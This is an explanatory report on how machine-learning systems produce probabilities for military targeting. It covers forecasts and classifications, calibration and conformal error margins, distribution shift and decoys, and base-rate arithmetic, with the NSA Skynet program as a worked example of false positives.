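# Machine-Generated Probabilities in Military Targeting: How They Are Made, Used and Overseen

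## What do these systems predict, and what is a targeting decision?

Military targeting is the process by which armed forces choose what or whom to attack, match a weapon or other means to each target, and check the result afterwards. Computers have helped with this work for decades. More recently, armed forces have added machine-learning software, which learns patterns from past data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. It uses satellite images, drone video, intercepted calls and phone records to estimate the probability that an attack is coming, that a vehicle is a missile launcher, or that a man belongs to an armed group. Commanders and their staffs weigh these estimates, along with much else, when they decide whether to strike.

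### Three kinds of output

The numbers look alike on a screen, but they answer different questions and go wrong in different ways.

A forecast concerns something that has not happened yet. "Will an armed group attack this district within 48 hours?" is a usable forecasting question because it specifies an event, a place and a period. A system might answer with an event probability of 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two days later, the staff will usually know whether the attack happened. It takes the outcomes of a few hundred such forecasts, not just one, to judge whether the system's probabilities are good estimates.

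A classification concerns something that is already true or false. A vehicle under trees is either a launcher or a lorry, but the observer doesn't know which. The software typically gives each vehicle a score that ranks it from less to more launcher-like, and staff choose the threshold above which it flags a vehicle. A score of 0.85 does not mean an 85% chance of a launcher until someone has compared past scores with what the vehicles turned out to be. Classifying people is harder. A photograph can't show that someone is a fighter the way it can show a launch rail, so the software has to infer this from calls, contacts and movements. A strike can also destroy the evidence needed to check the classification, so nobody may ever learn whether it was correct.

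An estimate of effects predicts what would happen if the commander acted. For example, staff might estimate that a bomb hitting a particular building at two in the morning would harm three civilians, with a range from zero to nine. The estimate changes with the weapon, the aimpoint and the hour. Staff can check it only for strikes that go ahead, not for options the commander turned down.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

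A decision support system is software that gives people analyses, predictions or recommendations and leaves the decision to them. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, sort these systems by function into those that describe, those that predict and those that prescribe a course of action, though one system may do all three. A recommendation is usually based on one of the outputs above. For example, a ranked list of targets may be based on classification scores that the commander never sees. The same researchers caution that the word "support" implies that the software strengthens human judgement, when it may sometimes weaken it.

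An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has switched it on. It need not contain any artificial intelligence, and some definitions include landmines. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) compares what happens when an autonomous weapon and a decision support system mistake a civilian for a fighter, a false positive. The autonomous weapon will attack the civilian unless something stops it. With decision support, harm follows only if a person believes the output and acts on it, so the safeguard is that person's ability to challenge, correct or ignore the output.

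In practice the line is less firm. The same equipment can fall on either side of it depending on a setting. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot air defence missile. In manual mode, the operator decides whether to fire at a target the system has selected, while in "auto-fire" mode the system fires by itself. Habit can also blur the line. Blanchard and Bruun worry that an operator may become a "passive approver", and Nadibaidze and colleagues worry that one may become a rubber stamp.

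For example, if a system nominates 100 people as fighters, ten of them wrongly, and the reviewer rejects two, at least eight wrong nominations are approved, however conscientious the reviewer is. A high approval rate can mean either that the nominations were good or that review is ineffective, and an outsider who knows only the rate cannot tell which. When review is ineffective, it does little more than delay attacks based on the machine's errors.

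### The targeting cycle

The person who approves a strike is also only one of many who shaped it. The fullest public account of targeting in the US armed forces is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the doctrine for operations that involve more than one service. It divides targeting into a cycle of six phases, which may overlap or repeat. The Joint Targeting School still teaches this cycle, with a lesson on each phase in its *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026).

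Take an invented case, in which a commander wants to stop missile attacks on a port.

1. The commander sets the objective and the priorities, lays down criteria for identifying targets, and says who may approve them.
2. Analysts study the enemy's missile force as a system of launchers, fuel stores, resupply vehicles and command posts, and open an electronic folder on each possible target. This is target development. A board then validates each candidate, which means checking it against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders that say when forces may fire). Those that pass go onto a target list.
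3. Specialists work out which weapons or other means could produce the wanted effect on each target, and estimate the harm to civilians.
4. The commander approves, rejects or amends a prioritised list, and planners assign aircraft, missiles or troops to it.
5. Units plan their missions and carry them out, after confirming that each target is what the folder describes and still worth attacking.
6. Analysts assess the damage and advise whether to attack again.

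Alongside the target lists, the staff keep a no-strike list of places that the law or the rules of engagement protect, such as hospitals, schools and embassies. In the second phase, the commander can also ask intelligence agencies to review targets that carry a high risk of mistaken identity or that also serve civilians. The doctrine calls this optional check vetting. The agencies' answers are meant to make the uncertainty clear, but they do not bind the commander, and the person who orders the strike still bears its risk.

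Targets fall into two groups according to time pressure. Planned targets are those the staff already know about and have prepared to attack, either at a fixed hour or on call. Targets of opportunity come up during operations, usually within the current 24-hour period. Some are already on a list but not due for attack in that cycle, while others are new, like a launcher that drives out of a tunnel. For targets of opportunity, staff use a compressed sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require the same general standard of care for both groups, but concede that a target of opportunity may reach the point of attack with less detail in its folder. Staff are most tempted to rely on a fast machine classification for these targets, when they have the least time to check it.

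A targeting decision is a series of decisions by different people. One person decides that a man's phone records justify opening a folder on him, another that the folder is good enough, and a third that the strike should happen tonight. Blanchard and Bruun point out that autonomous weapons work only in the execution phase, whereas decision support can enter at any phase. A score that puts a name on a list in phase two may influence who dies more than anything the pilot sees in phase five.

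### The legal duties

Three duties under international humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, apply throughout the targeting cycle. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Civilians lose this protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. A building or vehicle is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage at the time. Proportionality forbids an attack, even on a lawful target, if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The law provides no formula for this comparison. Precaution requires attackers to take feasible steps to verify the target and reduce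 civilian harm, for instance by choosing another weapon or hour, and to call off the attack if the target turns out not to be lawful. A classification bears mostly on distinction and an estimate of effects mostly on proportionality, but how certain an attacker must be is a separate question.

### Probability before machine learning

Targeting staffs used probabilities long before any of them trained a model. The most familiar are expressed in words, which have official meanings for US intelligence analysts. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, defines "unlikely" as 20 to 45%, "likely" as 55 to 80% and "very likely" as 80 to 95% in its *Analytic Standards* (2015). The Defense Intelligence Agency also experimented with percentages in two of its main product lines as early as 1976.

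ODNI also requires analysts to distinguish the likelihood of an event from their confidence in the evidence and reasoning behind that judgement. An analyst may judge an attack 70% likely based on a dozen independent reports or on a single old one, and a commander would want to know which. The rules forbid stating a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, so that readers do not confuse them. A machine output of 0.73 looks more exact than "likely", which covers a range of 25 percentage points, but without an error estimate the commander learns nothing from it about the underlying evidence.

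Weapons specialists use explicit numbers. They enter a target's size, shape and hardness into models, along with details such as the altitude and angle of the attack, to calculate the probability of damage. They also work with planners to estimate the probability that the weapon arrives, given enemy defences, breakdowns and weather. If a weapon has a 0.9 probability of arriving and a 0.8 probability of damaging the target if it arrives, the overall probability of damage is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72.

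The collateral damage estimate is the most elaborate of the older methods. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) divides it into five levels. At each level, the analyst looks up a hazard distance for the weapon and draws a line that far out around the target. If no civilian object lies inside the line, the estimate is "low" and the analysis stops. Otherwise, the estimate is "high" and the analyst moves up a level, where tighter restrictions on the weapon, such as a fuze that delays the explosion until the bomb is underground, shrink the danger area. At the fifth level, the analyst estimates casualties using population density tables.

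In the first three levels, "low" means a less than 10% chance that an unprotected person standing in summer uniform on open, rolling ground would be seriously wounded. The fourth level assumes that civilians are indoors, so it uses damage to buildings instead. The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that the method leaves out weapons that malfunction, secondary explosions from stored fuel or ammunition, and people whose presence nobody could predict, such as pedestrians and passing drivers. The 2015 edition is no longer in force, so the thresholds may have changed, but the Joint Targeting School (2026) still trains analysts with tables of hazard distances and a casualty worksheet.

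In their doctrine, the Joint Chiefs of Staff rule out deciding by a numerical process alone when a strike may kill or injure civilians or destroy property.

Both the weapon models and the collateral damage estimate assume that the target has been correctly identified. In the invented launcher example, suppose a well-tested classifier gives a 0.85 probability that the object is a launcher. The chance of damaging an actual launcher is then 0.85 × 0.72, or about 0.61, and the chance of damaging something else is 0.15 × 0.72, or about 0.11. If the object is actually a family's lorry, the collateral damage estimate, however careful it is, leaves out the passengers because the analyst counted them as the target.

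### What machine learning changed

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates decision support systems to the 1970s, when experts built their intricate decision trees by hand. Machine learning replaced much of that work with training on large datasets. The most visible result is that a system can score many more cases. By 2019, US drones in the Middle East had gathered more than four million hours of video, according to Nadibaidze and colleagues. People went through such footage by eye before Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that began in 2017 and led to today's Maven Smart System.

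When a system scores a whole population, nearly everyone it examines is someone no analyst had any reason to suspect. In ordinary target development, by contrast, an analyst opens a folder because something has drawn attention to a particular person or place. According to Nadibaidze and colleagues, Skynet, a US National Security Agency program, took records from Pakistan's mobile phone network and scored everyone in them on how closely their travel and contacts resembled those of a terrorist courier. The scores reportedly informed drone strikes, though they were probably only one part of how targets were identified. Journalists have since described Lavender, an Israeli system that rated people in Gaza, in similar terms.

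The second change is speed. Software can point an analyst to unusual activity in near real time, in video that might once have waited days for someone to watch it. But nominating candidates faster does not make reviewing them faster. A team that examines 20 candidates in a ten-hour shift has half an hour for each. If the software supplies 200 and the team stays the same size, it has three minutes for each. In 2018 the Joint Chiefs of Staff urged commanders to automate the steps of the cycle where possible, but warned staff not to rely on automation in place of their own expertise.

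The third change is that a reviewer often cannot check how the system reached its answer. An older program might calculate an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, and anyone who doubted the answer could redo the calculation. A trained model combines a great many learned weights, and often neither its users nor its developers can explain a particular score in terms a person could check. Blanchard and Bruun add that there are still few methods for finding out when and how such systems will fail. An officer who doubts a human analyst's "likely" can ask which reports it rests on and what would change the analyst's mind. If a model gives a score of 0.85, the officer may be able to see the phone records it used but have no way to tell which of them affected the score.

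## How does a platform turn data into a probability with an error estimate?

To put a probability of 0.85 on a commander's screen, staff and engineers join records from different sources, define what the system should predict, gather past cases with known answers, train a model on them, convert its scores into probabilities and estimate how far off those may be. An error at any step passes into the final number, usually without any sign of it on the screen. Armed forces publish little about how their platforms do this, so most of the evidence on how well these steps work comes from civilian research on driving, medicine and image recognition.

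### Joining the records

A platform's software must work out which of its records concern the same person or object. It may match a phone to the man who registered it, although his brother has carried it since the spring. The man's file then contains his brother's calls, and the model calculates one score from data about both men. Records also go out of date, for example when a displaced family moves into a house that held weapons three months earlier.

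*Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, which Arthur Holland Michel wrote for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), lists further sources of error. Weather and interference degrade images and signals, human reports contain mistakes, and an enemy may broadcast fake radio signals. Early in the Iraq war, US forces often located targets using coordinates that were accurate only to within 100 metres. Combining data from several sources, each with its own errors, can increase total uncertainty.

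Holland Michel also warns against treating a gap in the data as proof that nothing is there, since some sensors cannot detect hidden objects. A gap can make civilians look suspicious too. A phone may go silent because a fighter is avoiding surveillance or because a family's power has failed, and a model trained on fighters' phones may raise the score in both cases.

### Defining the event and labelling past cases

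"Attack" is too vague to train a model on, even when a forecasting question names a place and a period. It might include a single mortar round, a rocket that explodes on its launcher, or a bomb that engineers find in time. Unless someone settles these cases beforehand, whoever checks the forecasts later can count them either way. A better definition would be "radar records at least one rocket launch from this district between 06:00 on Monday and 06:00 on Wednesday". "Belongs to an armed group" is harder to define, because it might cover a gunman, a cook, a party official or a member's cousin who lends the group a car.

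The model then needs labels, which are the recorded answers for past cases. For launchers, these might come from photographs of vehicles that someone has inspected on the ground. For attacks, they might come from incident logs, which omit unreported attacks. For membership of an armed group, they are often earlier analysts' judgements, which record suspicion rather than fact.

Suppose a system gives each of 100 men a 0.8 probability of belonging to a group, and the files label 80 of them as members. The probability matches the files exactly. But if a quarter of those 80 labels are wrong, and none of the other 20 men is a member, only 60 of the 100 belong to the group. More computing power would not fix this, because the model has learned to predict whom analysts suspect. A test that uses the same files would not reveal the problem.

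### Training and the raw score

Training begins with a model whose weights, the numbers that determine its output, are more or less arbitrary. The software runs a labelled case through the model, calculates a penalty for the difference between output and label, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the penalty. It repeats this across the whole dataset, often many times. Engineers keep some labelled cases out of training so that they can later test the model on them.

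A neural network that classifies images first produces one raw number per class. Say it produces 3 for "launcher" and 1 for "lorry". A function called softmax turns these into positive numbers that add up to 1. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each raw number, then divides each result by the sum of the results. Here e³ is about 20.1 and e¹ about 2.7, so "launcher" gets 20.1 / 22.8, or about 0.88. Many systems display this as the network's "confidence".

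The launcher score of 0.88 looks like a probability because softmax divides a total of 1 among the classes on its list. It does this for any image, even a photograph of a tractor or a blank wall. The calculation does not compare 0.88 with how often images given that score turned out to show launchers.

*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper from the German defence company HENSOLDT and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, describes an imagined scenario in which a submarine's camera picks up a whaling boat. A classifier trained on the 20 most common classes in a reference database of warships gives the boat 28% for "training ship", a broadly civilian class, and 20% for "patrol boat", a military one. A heatmap of the image shows that the harpoon on the bow raised the military score. The low numbers are useful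 because they prompt the officer to zoom in and identify the boat. However, the 20% does not mean that one in five such boats is a patrol boat. Whaling boats were probably missing from the training data, and another unfamiliar vessel might just as easily have scored 95%.

### Calibration

Probabilities are calibrated when they match observed frequencies. In symbols,

P(event | stated p) = p.

Probabilities are calibrated if the event is true in a share p of all the cases given probability p. Of 100 vehicles given a 0.8 probability of being launchers, about 80 should be launchers.

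To check calibration, an analyst sorts past predictions into bins, such as 0.7 to 0.8 and 0.8 to 0.9, and calculates how often the predictions in each bin proved true. A reliability diagram plots the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. A calibrated system follows the diagonal, while an overconfident one tends to fall below it at the high end. The expected calibration error summarises the diagram as the average gap between stated and observed values, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. This average can understate the gap at the top of the scale, which matters most because strikes are most likely there. For example, if 100 cases rated 0.6 contain 60 launchers and 100 cases rated 0.9 contain 80, the average error is five percentage points, but the error for the cases rated 0.9 is ten points.

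*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) prompted much of the modern concern with calibration. It found that the large image networks of the time were more accurate than older, smaller ones but much more overconfident. This is partly because, once a network classifies nearly all its training cases correctly, the software can still reduce the training penalty by pushing the outputs closer to 0 and 1. On a set of images showing 100 kinds of object, one network had an expected calibration error of 16.5%.

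The same researchers reduced this to 1.3% with temperature scaling, which divides the raw outputs by a single number, the temperature, before applying softmax. Engineers choose the temperature that best fits a set of held-out cases. With a temperature of 2, the launcher's raw outputs of 3 and 1 become 1.5 and 0.5, and its score falls from 0.88 to 0.73. The classifier still ranks the classes for each image in the same order, so its accuracy does not change. Other recalibration methods fit an S-shaped curve (Platt scaling) or a rising series of steps (isotonic regression) to past scores and outcomes.

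Image models have since improved. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) compared 180 of them in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* and found that several newer designs were both accurate and well calibrated. Calibration still generally worsened as the test images became less like the training images, though more slowly in the best designs.

Faults in the labels also carry over into recalibration. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) built an artificial dataset in which experts would split 70 to 30 over some cases and, as is usual, recorded only the majority's answer. Temperature scaling reduced the model's calibration error from 3.25% to 1.11% when measured against those majority labels, but raised it from 6.26% to 9.64% when measured against the experts' split. The correction had made the model more confident about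 the cases on which experts disagreed. Something similar could happen if three of five analysts identify an object in a blurred image as a launcher and the file records only "launcher".

### Scoring a set of forecasts

The Brier score measures how good a set of probabilities is. For each case, it takes the difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and squares it. The score is the average over all n cases:

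Brier score = (1/n) Σ (p − y)².

Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 0.5 scores 0.25.

Suppose a system forecasts an attack with probability 0.8 on 100 occasions, and 60 attacks happen. Each of the 60 attacks adds (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, to the total, and each of the other 40 occasions adds 0.8², or 0.64. The total is 28, so the score, which is the average, is 0.28. That is worse than the 0.25 the system would get by always forecasting 0.5. If it had forecast 0.6 each time, each attack would have added 0.16 and each of the other occasions 0.36, for a score of 0.24. The 0.8 forecasts were too high by 0.2, and the square of that error is the 0.04 difference between the two scores.

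The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe.

A forecaster who says 0.6 every time is calibrated in this example, but the forecasts don't distinguish dangerous days from quiet ones. A better system might give 0.9 on 50 of the occasions, 45 of which bring attacks, and 0.3 on the other 50, 15 of which do. It is also calibrated, but it scores 0.15, and a commander could use it to decide where to send patrols.

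The 60 attacks are only a sample. If the true rate were 60%, the observed rate in 100 independent cases would fall within about ten percentage points of it 95% of the time. So the data fit a true rate between roughly 50% and 70%, and the forecast of 0.8 was too high. With six attacks in ten cases, the margin would be about 30 points either way, too wide to show whether 0.8 was wrong. Real attacks also cluster, so a hundred forecasts made during one offensive may provide little more information than a handful of independent ones. The margin should therefore be wider than the formula for independent cases gives.

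### Objects that a detector misses

An object detector has to find objects as well as classify them, which makes its calibration easy to misread. For *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on street scenes in clear daylight, then tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Two were poorly calibrated from the start and got worse. The expected calibration error of Faster R-CNN, an established design, rose from 0.20 in clear weather to 0.28 in rain, and that of DETR, a transformer model, rose from 0.44 to 0.58 at night. The other three, all from the YOLO family, stayed at about 0.02 or below in all conditions.

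Yet at night the YOLO models' scores fell by more than half on a standard measure of how well they find objects and label them correctly. One found only about one bus in eight. Calibration can stay good despite this because it is measured only on the objects a detector reports. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that a missed object has no confidence value, and that detectors produce many detections with confidence near zero. These can dominate the average, so the YOLO models may be less well calibrated than their figures suggest.

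Recalibration does not recover objects that the detector missed. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews an experiment on foggy street scenes in which isotonic regression improved the confidence values, but the detector still became worse at locating objects.

*Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) explains that conventional detectors do not explicitly estimate uncertainty for areas outside their detections. This matters for civilians near a target. If a detector draws a box marked 0.9 around a launcher and nothing around the courtyard beside it, the officer has a number for the launcher but none for the chance that people are in the courtyard.

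### Probabilities stated by language models

Armed forces are also trying out large language models, which generate text. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists Defense Llama, a model that the US company Scale AI has demonstrated for command, targeting and summarising reports. If an officer asks such a model how likely an attack is, it may generate an answer such as "about 70%".

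The model generates that percentage as text, just as it generates the rest of its answer. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a language model has learned how people express confidence, but not how often they are right when they do. The paper advocates a rival kind of model, but experiments support its basic criticism. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small language models, with three to nine billion weights, give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are correct. Models' internal activity may be more informative than their stated confidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy inside the models it tested, but it was almost unrelated to the confidence they stated.

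Larger models do better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and required a probability with each answer. Guessing among four options and stating 25% each time would give a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which newer models have since overtaken, both scored 0.103. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than guessing, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

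Some language models can state useful probabilities, at least for questions about arithmetic, physical puzzles and the wording of novels. Only a record of the same model's past attack forecasts could show whether its "70%" for a rocket attack is also useful.

### Uncertainty from chance and from ignorance

A calibrated 0.6 can still come from different states of knowledge. A staff may have watched an armed group for years and know that it attacks on about 60% of market days, apparently at random, or it may know almost nothing about a group that arrived last week. Researchers call uncertainty from chance aleatoric and uncertainty from ignorance epistemic. More data of the same kind reduces ignorance but not chance. A commander might therefore wait for another drone pass if the uncertainty comes from ignorance, but would gain little by waiting if it comes from chance. US intelligence rules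 make a related distinction between an event's likelihood and the analyst's confidence in the judgement.

A single output of 0.6 does not show which kind of uncertainty is involved. One way to investigate is to train an ensemble of several models on the same task, with different starting weights or different samples of the data, and compare their outputs. If five models give 0.58, 0.59, 0.60, 0.61 and 0.62, they consistently rate yes as slightly more likely than no. If they give 0.15, 0.20, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95, the average is also 0.6, but the models disagree because the training data did not determine the answer. For object detectors, the combined confidence also depends on how the method treats models that found nothing. *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* (2026) divides the summed confidence by the number of models in the ensemble, including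 those that found nothing. If one detector in five reports an object at 0.9, the combined confidence is 0.18. Another method keeps the most confident prediction, which would leave it at 0.9.

The spread of predictions across an ensemble of models measures only the uncertainty that makes those predictions differ. Five models trained on the same mislabelled files will usually make the same mistake, which the spread will not reveal.

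Bayesian methods express uncertainty as a range of plausible values. The analyst starts with a prior, a statement of how plausible each value was before seeing the data, and updates it with the evidence. If the analyst first treats every attack rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible and then sees attacks in six of ten comparable weeks, there is a 95% probability that the true rate lies between about 0.31 and 0.83. With attacks in 60 of 100 weeks, the range narrows to between 0.50 and 0.69. Both ranges depend on the prior and on the assumption that the weeks really are comparable. A Bayesian neural network keeps a range of plausible values for each of its weights instead of a single value, and so produces a range of outputs. For large networks, engineers have to approximate the Bayesian calculation.

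### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction puts an error margin around the output of almost any model, such as a forecast of how many rockets a group will fire tomorrow. It requires no prior and no assumption about how the errors are distributed.

1. The analyst takes 99 past days that the model did not train on and records how far off the forecast was each day.
2. The analyst sorts the 99 errors from smallest to largest and, for 90% coverage, picks the 90th. Say it is 12 rockets.
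3. Tomorrow's forecast is 30, so the interval runs from 18 to 42.

For classifications, the same procedure gives a set of labels. A clear image might produce "launcher" alone, and a poor one "launcher or lorry".

The interval or set is guaranteed to contain the true answer with a probability of at least 90%, provided that the old cases and the new one are exchangeable. *Conformal Inference for Experimental Attrition in Social Science Research* (2026) formally defines cases as exchangeable if shuffling their order would leave their joint probability distribution unchanged. In the example, this means that nothing distinguishes tomorrow from the 99 past days except that it comes last.

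The 90% is an average over all cases, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) warns that some groups can fare much worse. Suppose 900 vehicles are photographed by day and 100 by night, and the label sets contain the right answer for 864 of the daytime vehicles and 36 of the night-time ones. Overall coverage is exactly 90%, but night-time coverage is only 36%. Engineers can check groups they have thought of, such as night images, if they have enough labelled cases from each. But *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains that no method can give an exact guarantee for a particular case without assumptions about the underlying distribution. A commander therefore cannot assume that "90% coverage" means a 90% chance of being right about a particular vehicle on a particular night.

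The guarantee also fails when conditions change. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested kidney disease prediction models with a coverage target of 90%. When the patients came from a different population, coverage fell from 97% to between 22% and 25%. Some models still gave a single, definite answer for nearly every patient, and about three quarters of those answers were wrong.

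### When the battlefield differs from the data

That fall in coverage results from distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use. Temperature scaling, ensembles, Bayesian intervals and conformal prediction all draw on past cases, so their error estimates describe how wrong the model would be if new cases resembled the old ones, which in war they often don't. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a targeting model that learned from vehicles in forests and misidentifies vehicles in a desert. They add that engineers can worsen the problem by repeatedly tuning a system to the one environment where they test it.

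Radar research shows how much a network can learn from the background alone. For more than 25 years, researchers have tested vehicle recognition on MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles, and networks now score about 99%. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the middle of every image, leaving only a thin frame of ground, and retrained the network. It still classified 73% of the images correctly, against 10% for guessing. The network could use the background clutter, which had a different pattern for each type of vehicle.

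Shaya then trained the network on a newer set of 40 civilian vehicle types, using images from two simple scenes of sandstone and bare soil. It was 96.8% accurate on held-out images from those scenes, but only 22.8% accurate in factory, urban and woodland scenes. A developer with data from only the first two scenes would have reported an error rate of about 3%, when the rate in the other scenes was about 77%. When Shaya blanked out everything except a square around the vehicle, accuracy in the new scenes rose to 30.8%, so the unfamiliar background had caused some of the errors.

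Accuracy also fell as the radar's viewing angle moved further from the angles in the training images. It averaged 57% when the nearest training images were 15 degrees from the test angle, and 26% when they were 45 degrees away. When most vehicle types had training images from the test angle and a few did not, the network usually mistook those few for one of the types that did. A targeting system could likewise label an enemy's new or rarely photographed vehicle as a familiar one.

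These experiments measured accuracy, but the same kind of change can also make a model's stated confidence unreliable. *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), which uses MSTAR images, describes such shifts as a significant challenge for calibration, especially when training data are scarce. Training data on an enemy's equipment are usually scarce.

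Software can often detect that the data have changed, but this may not show how much less reliable its error estimates have become. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) followed eight supply-chain prediction tasks through the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Standard checks detected a shift in all eight but gave almost no indication of how far coverage would fall, which ranged from less than one percentage point to more than 70. Models that relied mainly on a single input tended to fail worst. This is only a correlation across a small number of tasks, but it is a useful warning for any system whose score depends heavily on one input, such as phone contacts.

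Deception is worse than ordinary shift because an enemy can choose the changes that cause the most errors. The ICRC, in its comments on Holland Michel's report, says that adversaries behave in deceptive ways that "quickly render training data obsolete". Suppose that in testing, 90 of every 100 objects rated 0.9 were real launchers. The enemy then puts out 100 decoys that look the same in the sensor data. The system now rates 200 objects at 0.9, but only 90 of them (45%) are launchers. An ensemble may not help because all its members learned the same outline, and a conformal set may still contain only the label "launcher". The error estimates will stay too small until someone inspects enough of the objects to find the decoys and feeds the results back into the system.

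## How many of the people a system flags are wrongly flagged?

A classifier with a low error rate can still flag more civilians than fighters if fighters are rare in the population it examines. There are then so many more civilians that the small share it wrongly flags can outnumber the fighters it correctly flags, even if it flags most of the fighters.

### The arithmetic of base rates

In a hypothetical territory with one million adults, 30,000 belong to an armed group, a base rate of 3%. A classifier flags 90% of the members, or 27,000 people. It also flags 5% of the 970,000 adults who are not members, or 48,500 people. Only about 36% of the 75,500 people flagged are members, a share known as the classifier's precision. The rest, nearly two out of three, are false positives.

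In symbols, if b is the base rate, r the share of members flagged and f the share of everyone else flagged (the false-positive rate), then

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

Cutting f from 5% to 0.5% reduces the wrong flags to 4,850 and raises precision to about 85%. Catching more members barely raises precision. If the first classifier found all 30,000 members and still wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, its precision would rise only from 36% to 38%.

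The first classifier's developer could truthfully call it "95% accurate", because it classifies 948,500 of the million adults correctly. But a program that flagged nobody would classify 97% of them correctly. An officer who reads "95% accurate" may well think that 95 of every 100 people on the list are members, though only 36 are.

Precision also depends on where the classifier is used. Suppose staff take the better classifier, with its 0.5% false-positive rate, to a neighbouring territory of one million adults where only 3,000 are members. It flags 2,700 members and 4,985 other people, so precision falls from 85% to 35%, even though the classifier's error rates are unchanged. Precision can also fall in the original territory if most of the group's members flee or die and staff keep scoring the people who remain.

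### Moving the threshold

The table shows the first classifier at three thresholds. The middle row is the example above.

| Threshold | Members flagged | Others flagged | Members missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 18,000 (60%) | 4,850 (0.5%) | 12,000 | 79% |
| 75 | 27,000 (90%) | 48,500 (5%) | 3,000 | 36% |
| 60 | 29,100 (97%) | 145,500 (15%) | 900 | 17% |

The people added by lowering the threshold are less likely to be members than the precision of the whole list suggests. Lowering the threshold from 90 to 75 adds 52,650 people, of whom 17% are members. Lowering it again to 60 adds 99,100 people, of whom about 2% are members. That is below the base rate of 3%, so a person picked at random from the whole adult population is more likely to be a member than someone in this last group.

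The right threshold depends on what the list is for. Analysts choosing phones to examine more closely can tolerate many false positives, but a list of people to kill should contain far fewer, so it is dangerous for staff to use the first kind of list as the second. Staff who run short of targets can always get more by lowering the threshold, even if they have no new information about anyone.

### Skynet: seven known couriers and 55 million phones

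The US National Security Agency (NSA) program Skynet scored phone users in Pakistan to find couriers for al-Qaeda's leaders, a group that made up far less than 3% of the population. It covered about 55 million phones and used 80 measures of how people travelled and made calls. The NSA's slides on the program, *SKYNET* (2015), date from June 2012, and the news site The Intercept published them in May 2015.

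The analysts had only seven known courier phones. They hid each one in turn, trained the model on the other six, and checked how the hidden phone scored. For comparison, they used 100,000 phones chosen at random and assumed that none belonged to a courier. At the threshold where the model missed half the known couriers, it wrongly flagged 0.18% of the random phones. The analysts then added training examples from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier", and the false-positive rate fell to 0.008%.

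Even these low rates would produce many wrong flags because the population is so large. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* calculated that the model would wrongly flag about 99,000 phones at a rate of 0.18%. At 0.008%, it would wrongly flag 4,400. The number of real couriers is unknown, but if there were 100, the model would find 50 of them, and its precision would be about 0.05% at the higher rate and 1.1% at the lower one. If there were 1,000, only about one flagged phone in ten would be a courier's, even at the lower rate.

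These rates are uncertain because they rest on small counts. In a test on 100,000 phones, a rate of 0.008% is only eight phones, so a few more or fewer by chance would shift the estimated total for Pakistan by thousands. Seven couriers are too few to measure a miss rate reliably. If the model had found four of the seven, its true detection rate might be anywhere from about 18% to 90%.

The NSA's analysts had some reason to think they were "on the right track". Of the 500 highest-scoring phones, 21 were already "tasked", meaning that the agency had chosen them for surveillance, whereas a random draw of 500 would have contained fewer than one on average. But a phone under surveillance was not necessarily a courier's, and the other 479 were not under surveillance. The number of tasked phones also rose from five to 21 only after the analysts added the examples from intelligence reports to the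 training data. If they left those phones in the population they ranked, some of the 21 may simply have been phones the model was trained on.

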